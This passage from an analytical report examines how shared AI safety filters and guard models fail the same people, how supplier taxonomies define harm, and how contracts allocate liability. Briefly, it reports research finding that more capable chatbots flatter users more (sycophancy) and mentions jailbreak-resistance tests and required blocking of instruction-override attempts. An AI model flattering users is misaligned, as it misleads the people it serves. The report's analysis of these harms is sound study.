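Applications that share a classifier can still set different thresholds. That helps with borderline messages, but a harmful message that the classifier scores at 0.1 will get past almost all of those thresholds.

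### People whom every forum blocks

The same arithmetic applies to harmless posts. Suppose 1,000 people each post one harmless message to ten forums, and each forum wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the messages it receives. The forums make 500 mistakes in total. With independent filters, about 401 people lose at least one post, and almost certainly nobody loses all ten. With one shared filter, 50 people lose all ten posts and the other 950 lose none.

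The second outcome seems worse, although the filters are equally accurate. Someone who loses a post on one forum can still speak on the others, while the 50 have no alternative. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes such cases as severe bottlenecks and cites an argument by the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that excluding someone everywhere is unfair even if overall accuracy is high. The same people will probably lose their next post too, because filters often react to a dialect or the name of a minority group.

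### What theories of hiring imply for filters

Much of the theory of monoculture comes from research on hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. The two human evaluators rank candidates independently, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

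Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a more accurate algorithm can make two firms competing for hires worse off. For any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose whatever the other did, even though together they would hire better people if both used human evaluators. The proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings put different candidates first, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm must do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate, because the competitor then leaves better candidates behind.

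A hiring committee with two posts to fill shows why the result is plausible. After hiring its first choice, the committee can take the next person on its list or meet again and draw up a new list. Under the first condition, drawing up a new list is better because it adds information. When firms share an algorithm, the firm that hires second doesn't get that information.

This result depends on scarcity, so it does not carry over directly to filters. A candidate hired by one firm is no longer available to the other, but a message accepted by one forum can still appear on the rest. Even in hiring, the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on it in a related model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. The incentive problem still applies to filters, because each developer has good reason to choose the best free one and none bears all the harm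 when every filter fails the same person.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the term outcome homogenisation for the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if failures were independent. If two applications each fail 5 per cent of people, the expected share is 0.25 per cent. If the applications share one tool, the observed share is 5 per cent, which gives a ratio of 20. With ten applications the ratio would be 512 billion, so the measure is only useful for comparing groups with similar numbers of applications. In its basic form, it also assumes that everyone deals with every application exactly once.

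In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the objection that employers who share a hiring algorithm shut more people out of work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without however many algorithms the employers use. Hedden and Raghavan accept that different algorithms would give a person a better chance of passing somewhere if firms hired everyone above a fixed score. They set that case aside for hiring because it would mean that using different algorithms created more jobs. But a forum blocks whatever scores above its filter's threshold and has no fixed number of posts to accept, so the objection does apply when forums share a filter.

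### The shared ancestry of guard models

Different tools can still fail together. Bommasani and colleagues proposed that systems with common components, such as training data or a base model, would fail the same people more often. They tested this by training classifiers on German credit records and US census data, using either the same examples for all of them or separate samples from the same source. Using the same examples generally led to more shared failures, but error rates were almost identical, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would not have noticed the difference.

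Sharing a base model gave mixed results. On photographs of celebrities, classifiers built on one base model had fewer failures in common than classifiers trained from scratch. On text, failures overlapped most when the researchers trained only a small classifier on top of an unchanged base model, and less when they retrained the whole model. Suppliers usually fine-tune guard models, so a common base is a reason to check for shared failures but doesn't prove there are any.

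Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guard models and listed what each was built on.

| Base model family | Guard models | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen3Guard (3), YuFeng-XGuard (2), PolyGuard (2), Octopus | 8 |
| Llama (Meta) | Llama Guard (5), NemotronGuard | 6 |
| Gemma (Google) | ShieldGemma (2) | 2 |
| Mistral | WildGuard | 1 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | gpt-oss-safeguard | 1 |

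Two families account for 14 of the 18 models. Some of these are sizes or versions of one product, but even counting each product once, four of the nine are built on Qwen. The researchers chose which models to test, so the list doesn't measure how many applications use each family.

Competing labs also share training data. Meta used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, for four of the Llama Guard models, and Google used it for both ShieldGemma models. The overlap may be larger than this, because 13 of the 18 models were also trained on in-house data that outsiders can't inspect.

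A guard model's supplier is a poor guide to which model it was built on. NVIDIA built an earlier guard model, Aegis Guard, on Meta's Llama Guard. *ThinkGuard* (2025) compares sample outputs and finds that the two behave very similarly. A developer who added Aegis Guard to check Llama Guard's results would probably have gained little. NVIDIA has since built guard models on Llama 3.1 and on Gemma, so two NVIDIA products may differ more than Aegis Guard and Llama Guard did.

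Safety tools that were built independently can still fail on the same content if their taxonomies omit the same category. Neither OpenAI's moderation endpoint nor Microsoft's filter covers unqualified medical advice, so both will let nearly all of it through, however different their models are.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Most measurements of correlated error come from general language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. In a second comparison, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

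Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but models from different companies were not always independent. One model from Google and one from Writer, a business software company, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that counting suppliers can overstate how diverse a group of models is.

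More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Question difficulty probably explains little of this trend. Strong models' errors would be similar if they missed only the hardest questions and each of those had one especially tempting wrong answer. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

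If guard models follow this trend, better filters will fail less often, but a larger share of their failures will overlap. That could still be a worthwhile trade-off. If ten applications replaced their independent filters, which each miss 5 per cent of harmful messages, with one shared filter that misses 2 per cent, the average number of applications that let a given harmful message through would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. But the chance that all ten fail together would rise from almost nothing to 2 per cent.

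Multiple-choice tests are indirect evidence about filters, because two models can choose different wrong answers to a question, while two filters that both miss a harmful message have made the same mistake. The relevant measure for filters is how often both are wrong about the same message.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, independent rankings would leave only 0.3 per cent of applicants without an interview, but the language models' rankings left out about 20 per cent. Some of those applicants were probably rightly excluded because they were unsuitable for the job.

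### What is known about deployed filters

Suppose two filters miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of harmful messages, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. Then:

share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two filters each miss 5 per cent, together they miss 0.25 per cent when the correlation between their failures is 0, about 2.6 per cent when it is 0.5, and the full 5 per cent when it is 1. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that nobody had measured whether any pair of safeguards fails independently, and the layers it tested in the laboratory did not. There still seems to be no published figure for deployed filters on ordinary traffic.

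The closest available evidence suggests that deployed filters differ a lot. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) generated more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups and scored them with seven systems, including OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation endpoints. Hateful sentences about "woke people" received an average score of 0.94 from Mistral's endpoint and 0.42 from OpenAI's.

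The results are mixed on whether an endpoint inherits its scoring from its developer's general model. Mistral's endpoint and its general model both gave unusually high scores to hateful sentences. OpenAI built its endpoint on GPT-4o, yet hateful sentences about Christians averaged 0.81 on the endpoint and 0.59 on GPT-4o.

Two filters can score a harmful message differently and still both miss it, as when they score it 0.1 and 0.35 and the threshold is 0.5. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective missed 75 per cent of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, a test set of mostly implicit hate, and Microsoft's older service missed 64 per cent. If both received the same texts, they must have missed at least 39 per cent in common, because the two figures add up to 139. Independent errors would give an overlap of 48 per cent, and the largest possible overlap is 64 per cent.

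Auditors could replace this range with an exact figure with almost no extra work. They already send the same messages to many filters, so they only need to count the messages that both filters in each pair miss. Kim and colleagues ask the organisations that run language-model leaderboards to do the equivalent.

A test can also miss a model's mistakes when the judge that supplies the correct answers makes the same ones. Wu and colleagues took most of their labels from a majority vote of three language models, one of them a Qwen model. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. The strong results of Qwen-based guards in TRACE may therefore be slightly inflated. This would be a milder version of the circularity that arose when researchers used Perspective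 both to filter training data and to grade the results.

Until someone publishes such figures, a developer who wants a second filter can test both filters on the same set of harmful messages. If each misses 5 per cent of 300 messages, each will miss about 15. They should have about one miss in common if their errors are independent, and nearly all 15 if the filters are closely related. If each also wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless messages, blocking whatever either one flags will wrongly block between 2 and 4 per cent.

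Research cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) found that combining AI models improved reliability less than half as much as would be expected if the models failed independently, and that the choice of models mattered far more than the prompts.

### Repairing a shared tool once for everyone

Monoculture also makes repairs easier, because fixing one shared tool can fix every application that uses it. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that bias in hiring is easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

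This argument is strongest for a filter that the supplier hosts. If OpenAI fixed a blind spot in its moderation endpoint, every developer who uses the "latest" version would get the fix without doing anything. But the supplier has to make the fix, and OpenAI's newest moderation model dates from 2024. A bad update would also reach all those developers at once.

Each developer who downloads a guard model has to install any fixes to it. The original Llama Guard from 2023 is still available to download, and its maker can't update copies already in use. The TRACE results, which include both plain and disguised requests, show how much difference the version makes.

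| Version | F1 on prompts | F1 on replies | More common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 (2023) | 39.9 | 34.7 | Misses |
| Llama Guard 2 (2024) | 70.5 | 63.4 | False alarms |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B (2024) | 73.1 | 66.0 | Misses |
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | 66.5 | 62.9 | Misses |

A developer who kept the first version missed a very large improvement, but one who installed every update would have ended up with a lower score than by stopping at the third version. Between the second and third versions, the main problem also changed from blocking too much to missing too much. This is only one test, and others might rank the versions differently, but it shows why a careful developer would retest before updating, even though retesting delays repairs.

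Fixes are even slower to reach models built on other models. NVIDIA built Aegis Guard on Llama Guard, so Aegis Guard could automatically inherit Llama Guard's blind spots. A later correction by Meta would help Aegis Guard's users only if NVIDIA retrained Aegis Guard or the users switched to another model.

When only some developers update a shared safety tool, the update reduces some harms sooner than others. Suppose ten applications share a filter that misses 5 per cent of harmful messages, and a new version misses only 3 per cent, all of which the old version also missed. Once one application updates, the chance that all ten let a given harmful message through falls to 3 per cent, but the chance that at least one does stays at 5 per cent until the last application updates. Someone who needs only one vulnerable application can therefore keep exploiting the old fault after most developers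 have fixed it.

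## Who decides what counts as unsafe

Applications that share a filter also share its definition of harm. A harmful message can get through because the filter misapplies the supplier's list of harms, or because the list omits that kind of harm. Better training can fix the first problem, but fixing the second requires someone to decide to add the missing category.

### From an argument to a number

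People disagree about whether a murder scene, an insult or blunt medical advice is harmful. A taxonomy settles such cases in advance so that a machine can count violations. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how this works. It describes a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that tests whether chatbots give harmful answers.

The MLCommons working group agreed on 12 hazards and defined each one. Outside companies wrote 24,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. Three people judged each reply in a sample by the written definitions, regardless of their own views, and the majority decided. MLCommons used these judgments to tune a group of language models that now judges the replies. A chatbot's score is the percentage of its replies that break the rules.

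Each definition settles a dispute over what counts as unsafe. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, the judges check for a disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is true. A chatbot can therefore pass after giving the wrong dose of a painkiller if it suggests seeing a doctor, and fail after giving the correct dose without a disclaimer. Few patients would define safe advice this way, but the rule is practical because the judges are not doctors.

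MLCommons then turns the score into a grade, mostly by comparison with other models. A chatbot gets a "Good" if it breaks the rules between 0.5 and 1.5 times as often as a reference model, the weaker of the two best small models with fairly open weights. If the reference broke the rules in 4 per cent of its replies, a chatbot that did so in 5.9 per cent would still be "Good". Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit of 0.1 per cent.

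A developer who adopts a filter also adopts decisions like these, often without reading them. According to Mozilla.ai's manual, its software inserts the hazard categories into every Llama Guard request, so the developer need never see them. Definitions also spread through training data, as Jigsaw's idea of toxicity did. Choi and colleagues, from KAIST and KakaoBank, based ExpGuard's 13 harm categories partly on the MLCommons list. They also used labels from OpenAI's moderation endpoint to choose real conversations for training ExpGuard. If a Korean bank used ExpGuard, its customers would be subject to ideas of harm that came partly from an American lab.

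### Four lists compared

Llama Guard's list has 14 hazards. According to Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, 13 come from an MLCommons taxonomy, and the other is abuse of code interpreters, the tools that let a model run programs. AILuminate's 12 hazards are a later version of the same taxonomy.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) started from existing rules instead. It went line by line through eight government policies from the EU, the US and China and 16 policies from nine AI companies, extracted every risk found there, and sorted the resulting 314 risks into 45 groups. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) uses these categories as the basis for a safety test, although they are not a filter's list of what to block.

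| Harm | OpenAI endpoint (13 categories) | Llama Guard (14) | AILuminate (12) | AIR 2024 (314, in 45 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defamation and intellectual property | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Professional advice | No | Yes | Only without a disclaimer | Yes |
| Discrimination in decisions | No | No | No | Yes |
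| Manipulation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Flattery | No | No | No | No |
| Compulsive use | No | No | No | No |
| Harmful actions by agents | No | Abuse of code tools only | No | Yes |

The last column goes by the 45 groups, so one of the 314 narrower risks may touch on flattery or compulsive use.

Two lists can also use the same word for different things. OpenAI defines violence as any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, which includes a murder scene in a novel. AILuminate counts only replies that enable, encourage or endorse violent crime, and exempts characters in stories. OpenAI treats hateful content about chess players as harassment, but AILuminate's definition of hate doesn't cover demeaning people for their profession or politics.

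Even lists of unsafe content with a common origin differ. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives Llama Guard a definition that rules out all specialised medical advice, so an answer giving the correct painkiller dose would be classed as unsafe with or without a disclaimer. A developer who wants to use AILuminate's rule instead has to rewrite Meta's definition, which Meta allows.

A longer list of risks is not always better. AIR 2024 includes risks taken from Chinese rules, such as "subverting state power", and says that making companies avoid some of these risks amounts to censorship. It also shows that company policies vary widely. Only one specifically covered non-consensual nudity, and none covered harm to workers' rights and conditions, although a 2023 White House order on AI, since revoked, did. Companies also change their policies. OpenAI's 2024 version dropped the 2023 categories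 for depictions of violence and military uses.

### The charge of self-serving definitions

The claim that suppliers define safety to suit themselves rests on a chain of four steps:

1. The lists centre on what users say and what single outputs contain.
2. Harms from the supplier's own design and business choices, such as a chatbot that flatters people or keeps them talking, fall outside.
3. The supplier benefits from this.
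4. Therefore, the lists are narrow because narrowness serves the supplier.

The first step is largely true. AILuminate tests one prompt and one reply at a time, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this misses hazards that develop over a long conversation or through repeated use. Meta instructs Llama Guard to assess only the last message, with the earlier ones as context. Even the company policies behind AIR 2024 are mostly terms of service and acceptable-use rules, which set out what customers may not do, and a company has little reason to list its own possible misconduct there.

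The second step needs qualifying. Llama Guard and AILuminate both cover privacy and intellectual property, and a lab's training can lead a model to violate either, for instance by repeating a private address or a copyrighted text. A list written purely to serve companies' interests might have left these categories out, although the risk of lawsuits also gives companies a selfish reason to include them. By contrast, no list in the table has a category for flattery or compulsive use, both of which are closely tied to making a product that people enjoy and return to.

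A lab that supplies both the safety tool and the model earns more when people use the model more. At a fixed price per token, it earns about four times as much from someone who sends 200 messages a night as from someone who sends 50 of the same length. A tool that discouraged long sessions would cut the lab's revenue as well as the developer's. A supplier such as NVIDIA, which earns its money from chips, benefits much less from long sessions.

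The fourth step is the weakest, because a supplier can benefit from an omission without having planned it. At least three other causes would produce similar lists.

### Other reasons for narrow lists

Single outputs are easier to label, but some harms can't be detected from a single output. Suppose a chatbot rejects a woman's loan application. The rejection may be correct, and discrimination shows up only if the chatbot approves the same application from a man. MLCommons's pilot study of bias tests for this with pairs of prompts that differ only in gender. Researchers can test for flattery by asking the same question several times, changing the opinion the user expresses, and checking whether the answer changes to match. A filter in a live application can't make these comparisons because it has only one version of the conversation.

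Independent testers also concentrate on content. Waibl and colleagues did so in the main moderation test in BELLS-O. They had no product to protect, but they had to test filters on harms that the filters might plausibly catch.

This explanation works for filters but not for test suites, which can send any number of paired prompts. A supplier could therefore help developers measure flattery if it wanted to. Petri, the testing program that Anthropic gave to a nonprofit, already includes checks for flattery, which is some evidence against the idea that labs generally want to avoid the subject.

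Customer demand is another plausible explanation for the omission. Before releasing gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI worked for months with ROOST, the open-source safety nonprofit, to find out what developers needed. A shop wants to stop insults and attempts to hijack its assistant, but it rarely worries that customers will talk to the assistant too much, so a narrow list is good enough. A company that makes AI companions needs a wider list more but has less reason to ask for one. Demand can therefore explain the omission without bad intent by the supplier, but it reflects what developers want, and the people at risk are their users.

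The law is a much poorer explanation. AIR 2024 lists ten risk categories that appear in the rules of the EU, the US and China, but gives the number as seven. OpenAI's 13 categories clearly cover only one of the ten, criminal activity. Llama Guard and AILuminate cover about five: crime, professional advice, violations of specific rights such as intellectual property, and two privacy categories. None of the three lists covers automated decisions, discriminatory activities, unsafe autonomous systems, unfair market practices or misrepresentation.

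Some laws also cover harms that the filters' lists omit. The EU's AI Act restricts manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people. China requires an ethical review of some systems that strongly influence people's behaviour, emotions or health. A content filter would often be the wrong way to comply with such rules. For example, a bank can't make its lending fair by screening the wording of its letters. But a supplier can't say that it chose its categories simply by following the law, which explains the inclusion of child abuse and help with crime better than it explains the omissions.

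Keeping filters narrow can also reasonably be defended, because a short list of obvious harms gives the supplier less power over what people may say. A filter for manipulation would have to distinguish it from ordinary persuasion in advertisements, sermons and election campaigns, and the supplier would make that judgement for thousands of applications.

The evidence therefore supports most of the charge but not its conclusion about motive. Measurement problems and customer demand would probably lead to much the same filters even if no supplier profited from long conversations. Self-interest is more likely to affect which other tools a lab builds. A lab with a popular chatbot can use its logs to study compulsive use. If it found reliable warning signs and kept them to itself while giving away a filter for hate speech, self-interest would be the best explanation.

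### Letting developers write the definitions

Models that read a policy prompt weaken the charge that labs decide what counts as unsafe, because the developer can write the rules. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) gave the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model Wikipedia's policy on vandalism, which is unlike the harms on any lab's list. The model judged 90 per cent of 100 edits correctly, compared with 86 per cent for the general model it was built on. But Zhang and colleagues found that the larger version was much less reliable when rules had exceptions.

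Writing a good policy is also hard. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) observes that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. In March 2026, OpenAI therefore released a set of ready-made policies, formatted as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard and other reasoning models. They cover six subjects:

- graphic violent content
- graphic sexual content
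- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

This list is broader than OpenAI's 13 categories because it includes a policy on romantic roleplay. That policy covers the kind of relationship a chatbot offers a teenager, which is partly a matter of product design. But none of the six policies covers compulsive use. One of the two outside organisations that advised OpenAI, everyone.ai, has written its own first policy on risks such as exclusivity and overreliance. OpenAI included this in its announcement, so it was not trying to hide the gap.

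OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and tells developers to adapt them and combine them with other safeguards, including changes to the product itself. It also says they don't include everything in its internal policies, so a developer who relies on them alone has a less complete policy than the one OpenAI applies to its own products. Many small teams will presumably copy the prompts unchanged. Their entire policy for teenagers would then cover only the six subjects OpenAI chose, even though the model could enforce rules on others.

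Anyone can propose changes through the ROOST Model Community. People who disagree with a policy can also publish a different version without OpenAI's permission, which was never possible with the categories in the moderation endpoint.

### When a tool and its test share a taxonomy

A benchmark's labels depend on somebody's definition of harm, so a tool that uses the same definition has an advantage. Suleymanov and colleagues tested gpt-oss-safeguard on chatbot replies to nine kinds of attack, which three people had labelled according to the MLCommons policy. The model classified 91.9 per cent of the replies correctly. They say this was expected, because the model's instructions followed the same taxonomy.

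Their other results allow a rough check. The table compares accuracy on those replies with average accuracy across eight other datasets.

| System | Replies labelled by the MLCommons policy | Average of eight other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 91.9% | 82% |
| JailJudge, several agents using gpt-oss-20b | 91.9% | 86% |
| WildGuard | 88.5% | 86% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 81.5% | 77% |
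| Llama Guard 3 | 64.1% | 75% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard gained the most, about 10 points, as the paper's explanation would predict. But JailJudge, which combines the votes of several language-model agents, did equally well, and the paper doesn't attribute its score to a shared taxonomy. Llama Guard 3 was trained on an MLCommons taxonomy and did worse here than elsewhere. A shared taxonomy probably helped gpt-oss-safeguard, but it doesn't guarantee a high score, and the datasets also differ in difficulty. A cleaner experiment would label the same replies under two policies and check whether the ranking of the tools changed.

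The caution also applies to CourtGuard, the paper's own system. Two models debate as attacker and defender, both able to look up the MLCommons and OpenAI policies, and a third model gives the verdict. Its best accuracy on the same replies was 91.8 per cent. On the JailJudge dataset, one version scored 84 per cent with the MLCommons policy alone and 88.7 per cent with OpenAI's added. The extra policy may have made the system better at recognising harm in general, or it may have been closer to the definitions behind that dataset's labels.

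Suleymanov and colleagues also used the MLCommons policy to correct other people's labels. In one dataset, they changed the label from safe to unsafe on a reply that recommended cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. Most doctors would agree with that change. But if researchers routinely treat disagreement with one taxonomy as a labelling error, that taxonomy will look more and more accurate whether or not it is good.

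### How far "safetywashing" applies

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting improvements in a model's general capabilities as progress in safety. To find out which benchmarks make this possible, they gave 26 chat models 12 general tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined each model's results into one capability score. They then measured the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed.

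Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of moral knowledge and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore improve its score on either test just by training a bigger model. The correlations were low or negative for three bias tests (−0.37 to 0.33) and three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards (−0.43 to −0.28).

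Ren and colleagues describe public relations as one cause of safetywashing, especially when a company is under pressure from regulators or the public. Their example is Google DeepMind, which reported results from part of a bias test as a measure of safety. That part mainly measures question answering, and the test's creators included it only for comparison.

By this definition, most moderation filters are not safetywashing. Adding a filter to an application doesn't make the underlying model more capable, and in BELLS-O, newer or larger general models rarely caught more harmful requests than older or smaller ones from the same family. The charge would be more plausible if a lab released a general model that reasoned better and advertised its higher score for following written policies as a safety advance.

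A filter with a narrow list can also give people a "false sense of safety" if a developer calls an application safe because it passed checks in 13 categories. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) uses that phrase for the danger that the makers of MLCommons's first safety benchmark saw in their own work. They listed the benchmark's problems, and more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing them for AILuminate.

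Ren and colleagues' most relevant result for the taxonomies is a correlation of −0.67 between capability and resistance to sycophancy, the research term for telling users what they want to hear. More capable models tended to flatter people more. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and labs may have reduced the problem since. Even so, sycophancy grew as models improved, which makes it a poor harm to omit from all the taxonomies.

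### Who sits on the bodies that write shared lists

MLCommons grew out of a group that measured the speed of AI systems. It is a nonprofit in the US tax category for business associations, and its board includes people from universities and from small and large companies. The working group that wrote AILuminate's taxonomy was open to anyone and made decisions by consensus. The benchmark's three chairs came from Google, Stanford University and Eindhoven University of Technology.

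Employees of companies that supply safety tools were a minority of the roughly 100 people who signed the AILuminate paper. Eleven worked for Google, Meta or NVIDIA, including the first author, who was at NVIDIA. None listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon as an employer, and one worked at the European Commission's AI Office. The group also used several models to judge replies, because a single judge might favour systems from its own developer. This is evidence against the view that a few labs simply wrote the rules for themselves.

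Companies can influence the taxonomy without holding a majority. Volunteers led the work, which favours people whose employers will pay for their time. MLCommons also wanted the whole industry to adopt the taxonomy, and it is easier to agree on hazards such as child abuse and nerve gas than on how long a chatbot should keep a lonely person talking. Ghosh and colleagues describe the physical and nonphysical hazards as a minimum and expect some companies to be stricter, so they did not intend developers to treat the list as complete.

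The people affected had less say. The group wrote its guidelines in American English and followed US cultural norms, and it held no public comment period, as the paper acknowledges. MLCommons did commission some outside work. The Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech wrote Hindi prompts about hate and sex crimes with social workers, psychologists and journalists. Psychiatrists at Stanford developed a different way to assess replies about suicide, based on how suicidal the user seems, and a later version of the benchmark may adopt it. This work could improve how the benchmark tests existing hazards, but the outside contributors did not choose those hazards.

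AIR 2024 had a smaller team, from eight American universities and two companies, Virtue AI and Lapis Labs. The team recorded rules that others had written instead of voting on rules of its own, so the choice of documents mattered most. It left out the policies of Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba, which all supply safety tools, because those policies were too general to add new categories.

ROOST, which hosts the teen policies and whose backers include OpenAI and Google, lets outsiders comment on a policy after a lab has published it. MLCommons could go further by publishing its next list of hazards as a draft and answering the comments. This would take few resources, and parents or patients could then propose categories that no supplier has a reason to suggest.

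## Who is liable when the filter fails

If a chatbot's filter misses a message about self-harm and the user comes to harm, the user or their family could sue the developer, the lab that made the model, the supplier of the filter, or all of them. Who pays in the end depends on the contracts between those companies, negligence law and statutes. Under negligence law, anyone who failed to take reasonable care may owe compensation. Statutes can impose duties that no contract removes.

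### What the supplier's terms leave to the developer

In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, which covers developers who use its API, OpenAI promises that its services will broadly match their documentation and otherwise provides them "as is". The documentation for the moderation endpoint doesn't commit OpenAI to catching any particular share of harmful messages, so the promise gives little protection to a developer whose filter missed something. Under the agreement, the developer is solely responsible for how it uses the outputs and for judging whether they suit its purpose.

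The agreement also caps what either side can claim from the other at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except in cases such as gross negligence. A developer that spends $3,000 a year could recover at most $3,000, even if a failure cost it $1 million. For a developer that uses only the free endpoint, the cap is zero. Usually, neither side can claim for indirect losses such as lost profits. The January 2026 version keeps both limits, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

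The cap does not apply to indemnities, which are promises to pay another party's legal costs and damages. Developers must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to their applications. Suppose an injured user wins $1 million and the court holds OpenAI responsible for 40 per cent. OpenAI could ask the developer to pay that $400,000 as well. It might not succeed, because courts in many US states make one company pay for another's negligence only if the contract clearly says so, and OpenAI's clause doesn't mention negligence. A small developer may also be unable to pay.

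Microsoft's June 2026 terms are more explicit. They define "High-Risk Use" as any use in which a failure of the service could lead to death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. A crisis-support chatbot would probably qualify. The customer must cover all claims from such use, without limit, including claims that Microsoft was negligent. Microsoft's filter lets requests through unchecked when it is down, and the terms also require the customer to design its application to stay reasonably safe if the service fails.

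Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require somewhat less. The developer has to cover claims about use that breaks Anthropic's policies and about inputs or other data the developer provided. But the clause includes misuse by the developer's users, so a developer could owe Anthropic money because a stranger tricked the chatbot. The developer must also decide whether outputs suit its application and when a person should review them.

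Developers who download a guard model have even less recourse against its supplier. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard, disclaims all warranties and nearly all liability, and makes the user responsible for deciding whether the software is appropriate. But the developer doesn't have to indemnify the supplier unless it passes the model on and offers its own customers a warranty.

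### Indemnities that cover copyright

Suppliers also indemnify developers, but for a different kind of harm.

| Supplier | What the supplier covers | What happens if its filters are off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Intellectual property claims over outputs | No cover if the customer disabled, ignored or didn't use relevant filters |
| Microsoft | Intellectual property claims over outputs of covered products | No cover if the customer disabled or evaded filters, or left out a required one |
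| AWS | Intellectual property claims over outputs of listed Amazon products | No cover if the customer interfered with available filters or failed to enable them |
| Anthropic | Intellectual property claims over paid use and its outputs | No express condition |

None of these promises would help a developer whose chatbot encouraged a suicide, defamed someone or gave dangerous medical advice. Google's version, announced in *Shared fate* (Suggs and Venables, 2023), offered less than the title suggests. Google told customers it would take on the legal risk if someone challenged them "on copyright grounds".

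The limit has a reasonable explanation. The lab chose the training data, so it is well placed to judge the copyright risk, while the risk of injury depends heavily on what the developer builds. The filter conditions are also reasonable, like an insurer's refusal to pay for a fire if the owner switched off the sprinklers.

The conditions are broad, though, and a developer could lose cover without meaning to. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) limit the condition to "relevant" features, so a developer who skips the moderation endpoint probably keeps cover, because none of its 13 categories concerns copyright. But the same clause removes cover if the developer modified the output or combined it with another company's products. Read literally, this could exclude a developer who uses a rival's filter to mask phone numbers in a reply.

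Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* gives developers more certainty. The developer of a text-generating application must block copyrighted text and attempts to override instructions, tell the model not to infringe copyright, and test for copied material. The developer must also keep the test report and produce it if someone sues. If Microsoft adds a requirement for an existing service, customers get six months to comply.

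None of the filters on that list screens for hate, violence or self-harm. But Microsoft's main terms separately require that the customer has not disabled the product's "content filters", with no exception for approved changes. So a crisis service that got permission to turn off the self-harm filter might lose its copyright cover, which would make little sense. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists a November clarification of other AI terms but doesn't mention this condition.

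AWS indemnifies developers only if they turn on "available filters". It doesn't say whether these include Bedrock Guardrails, which it charges for separately. If they do, developers have to pay for Guardrails to keep the indemnity. The indemnity covers only listed Amazon products, so a developer who uses Claude through Bedrock has to rely on Anthropic's terms instead. AWS's list excludes the free versions of two of its coding assistants, and Anthropic covers only paid use, so developers who pay nothing tend to get the least protection.

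Switching off a safeguard can also breach the contract. AWS forbids customers to intentionally circumvent safety filters, and OpenAI's agreement has a similar rule about bypassing its safety measures. These rules shouldn't affect a developer who only uses a setting the supplier provides.

### When a developer owes its users a filter

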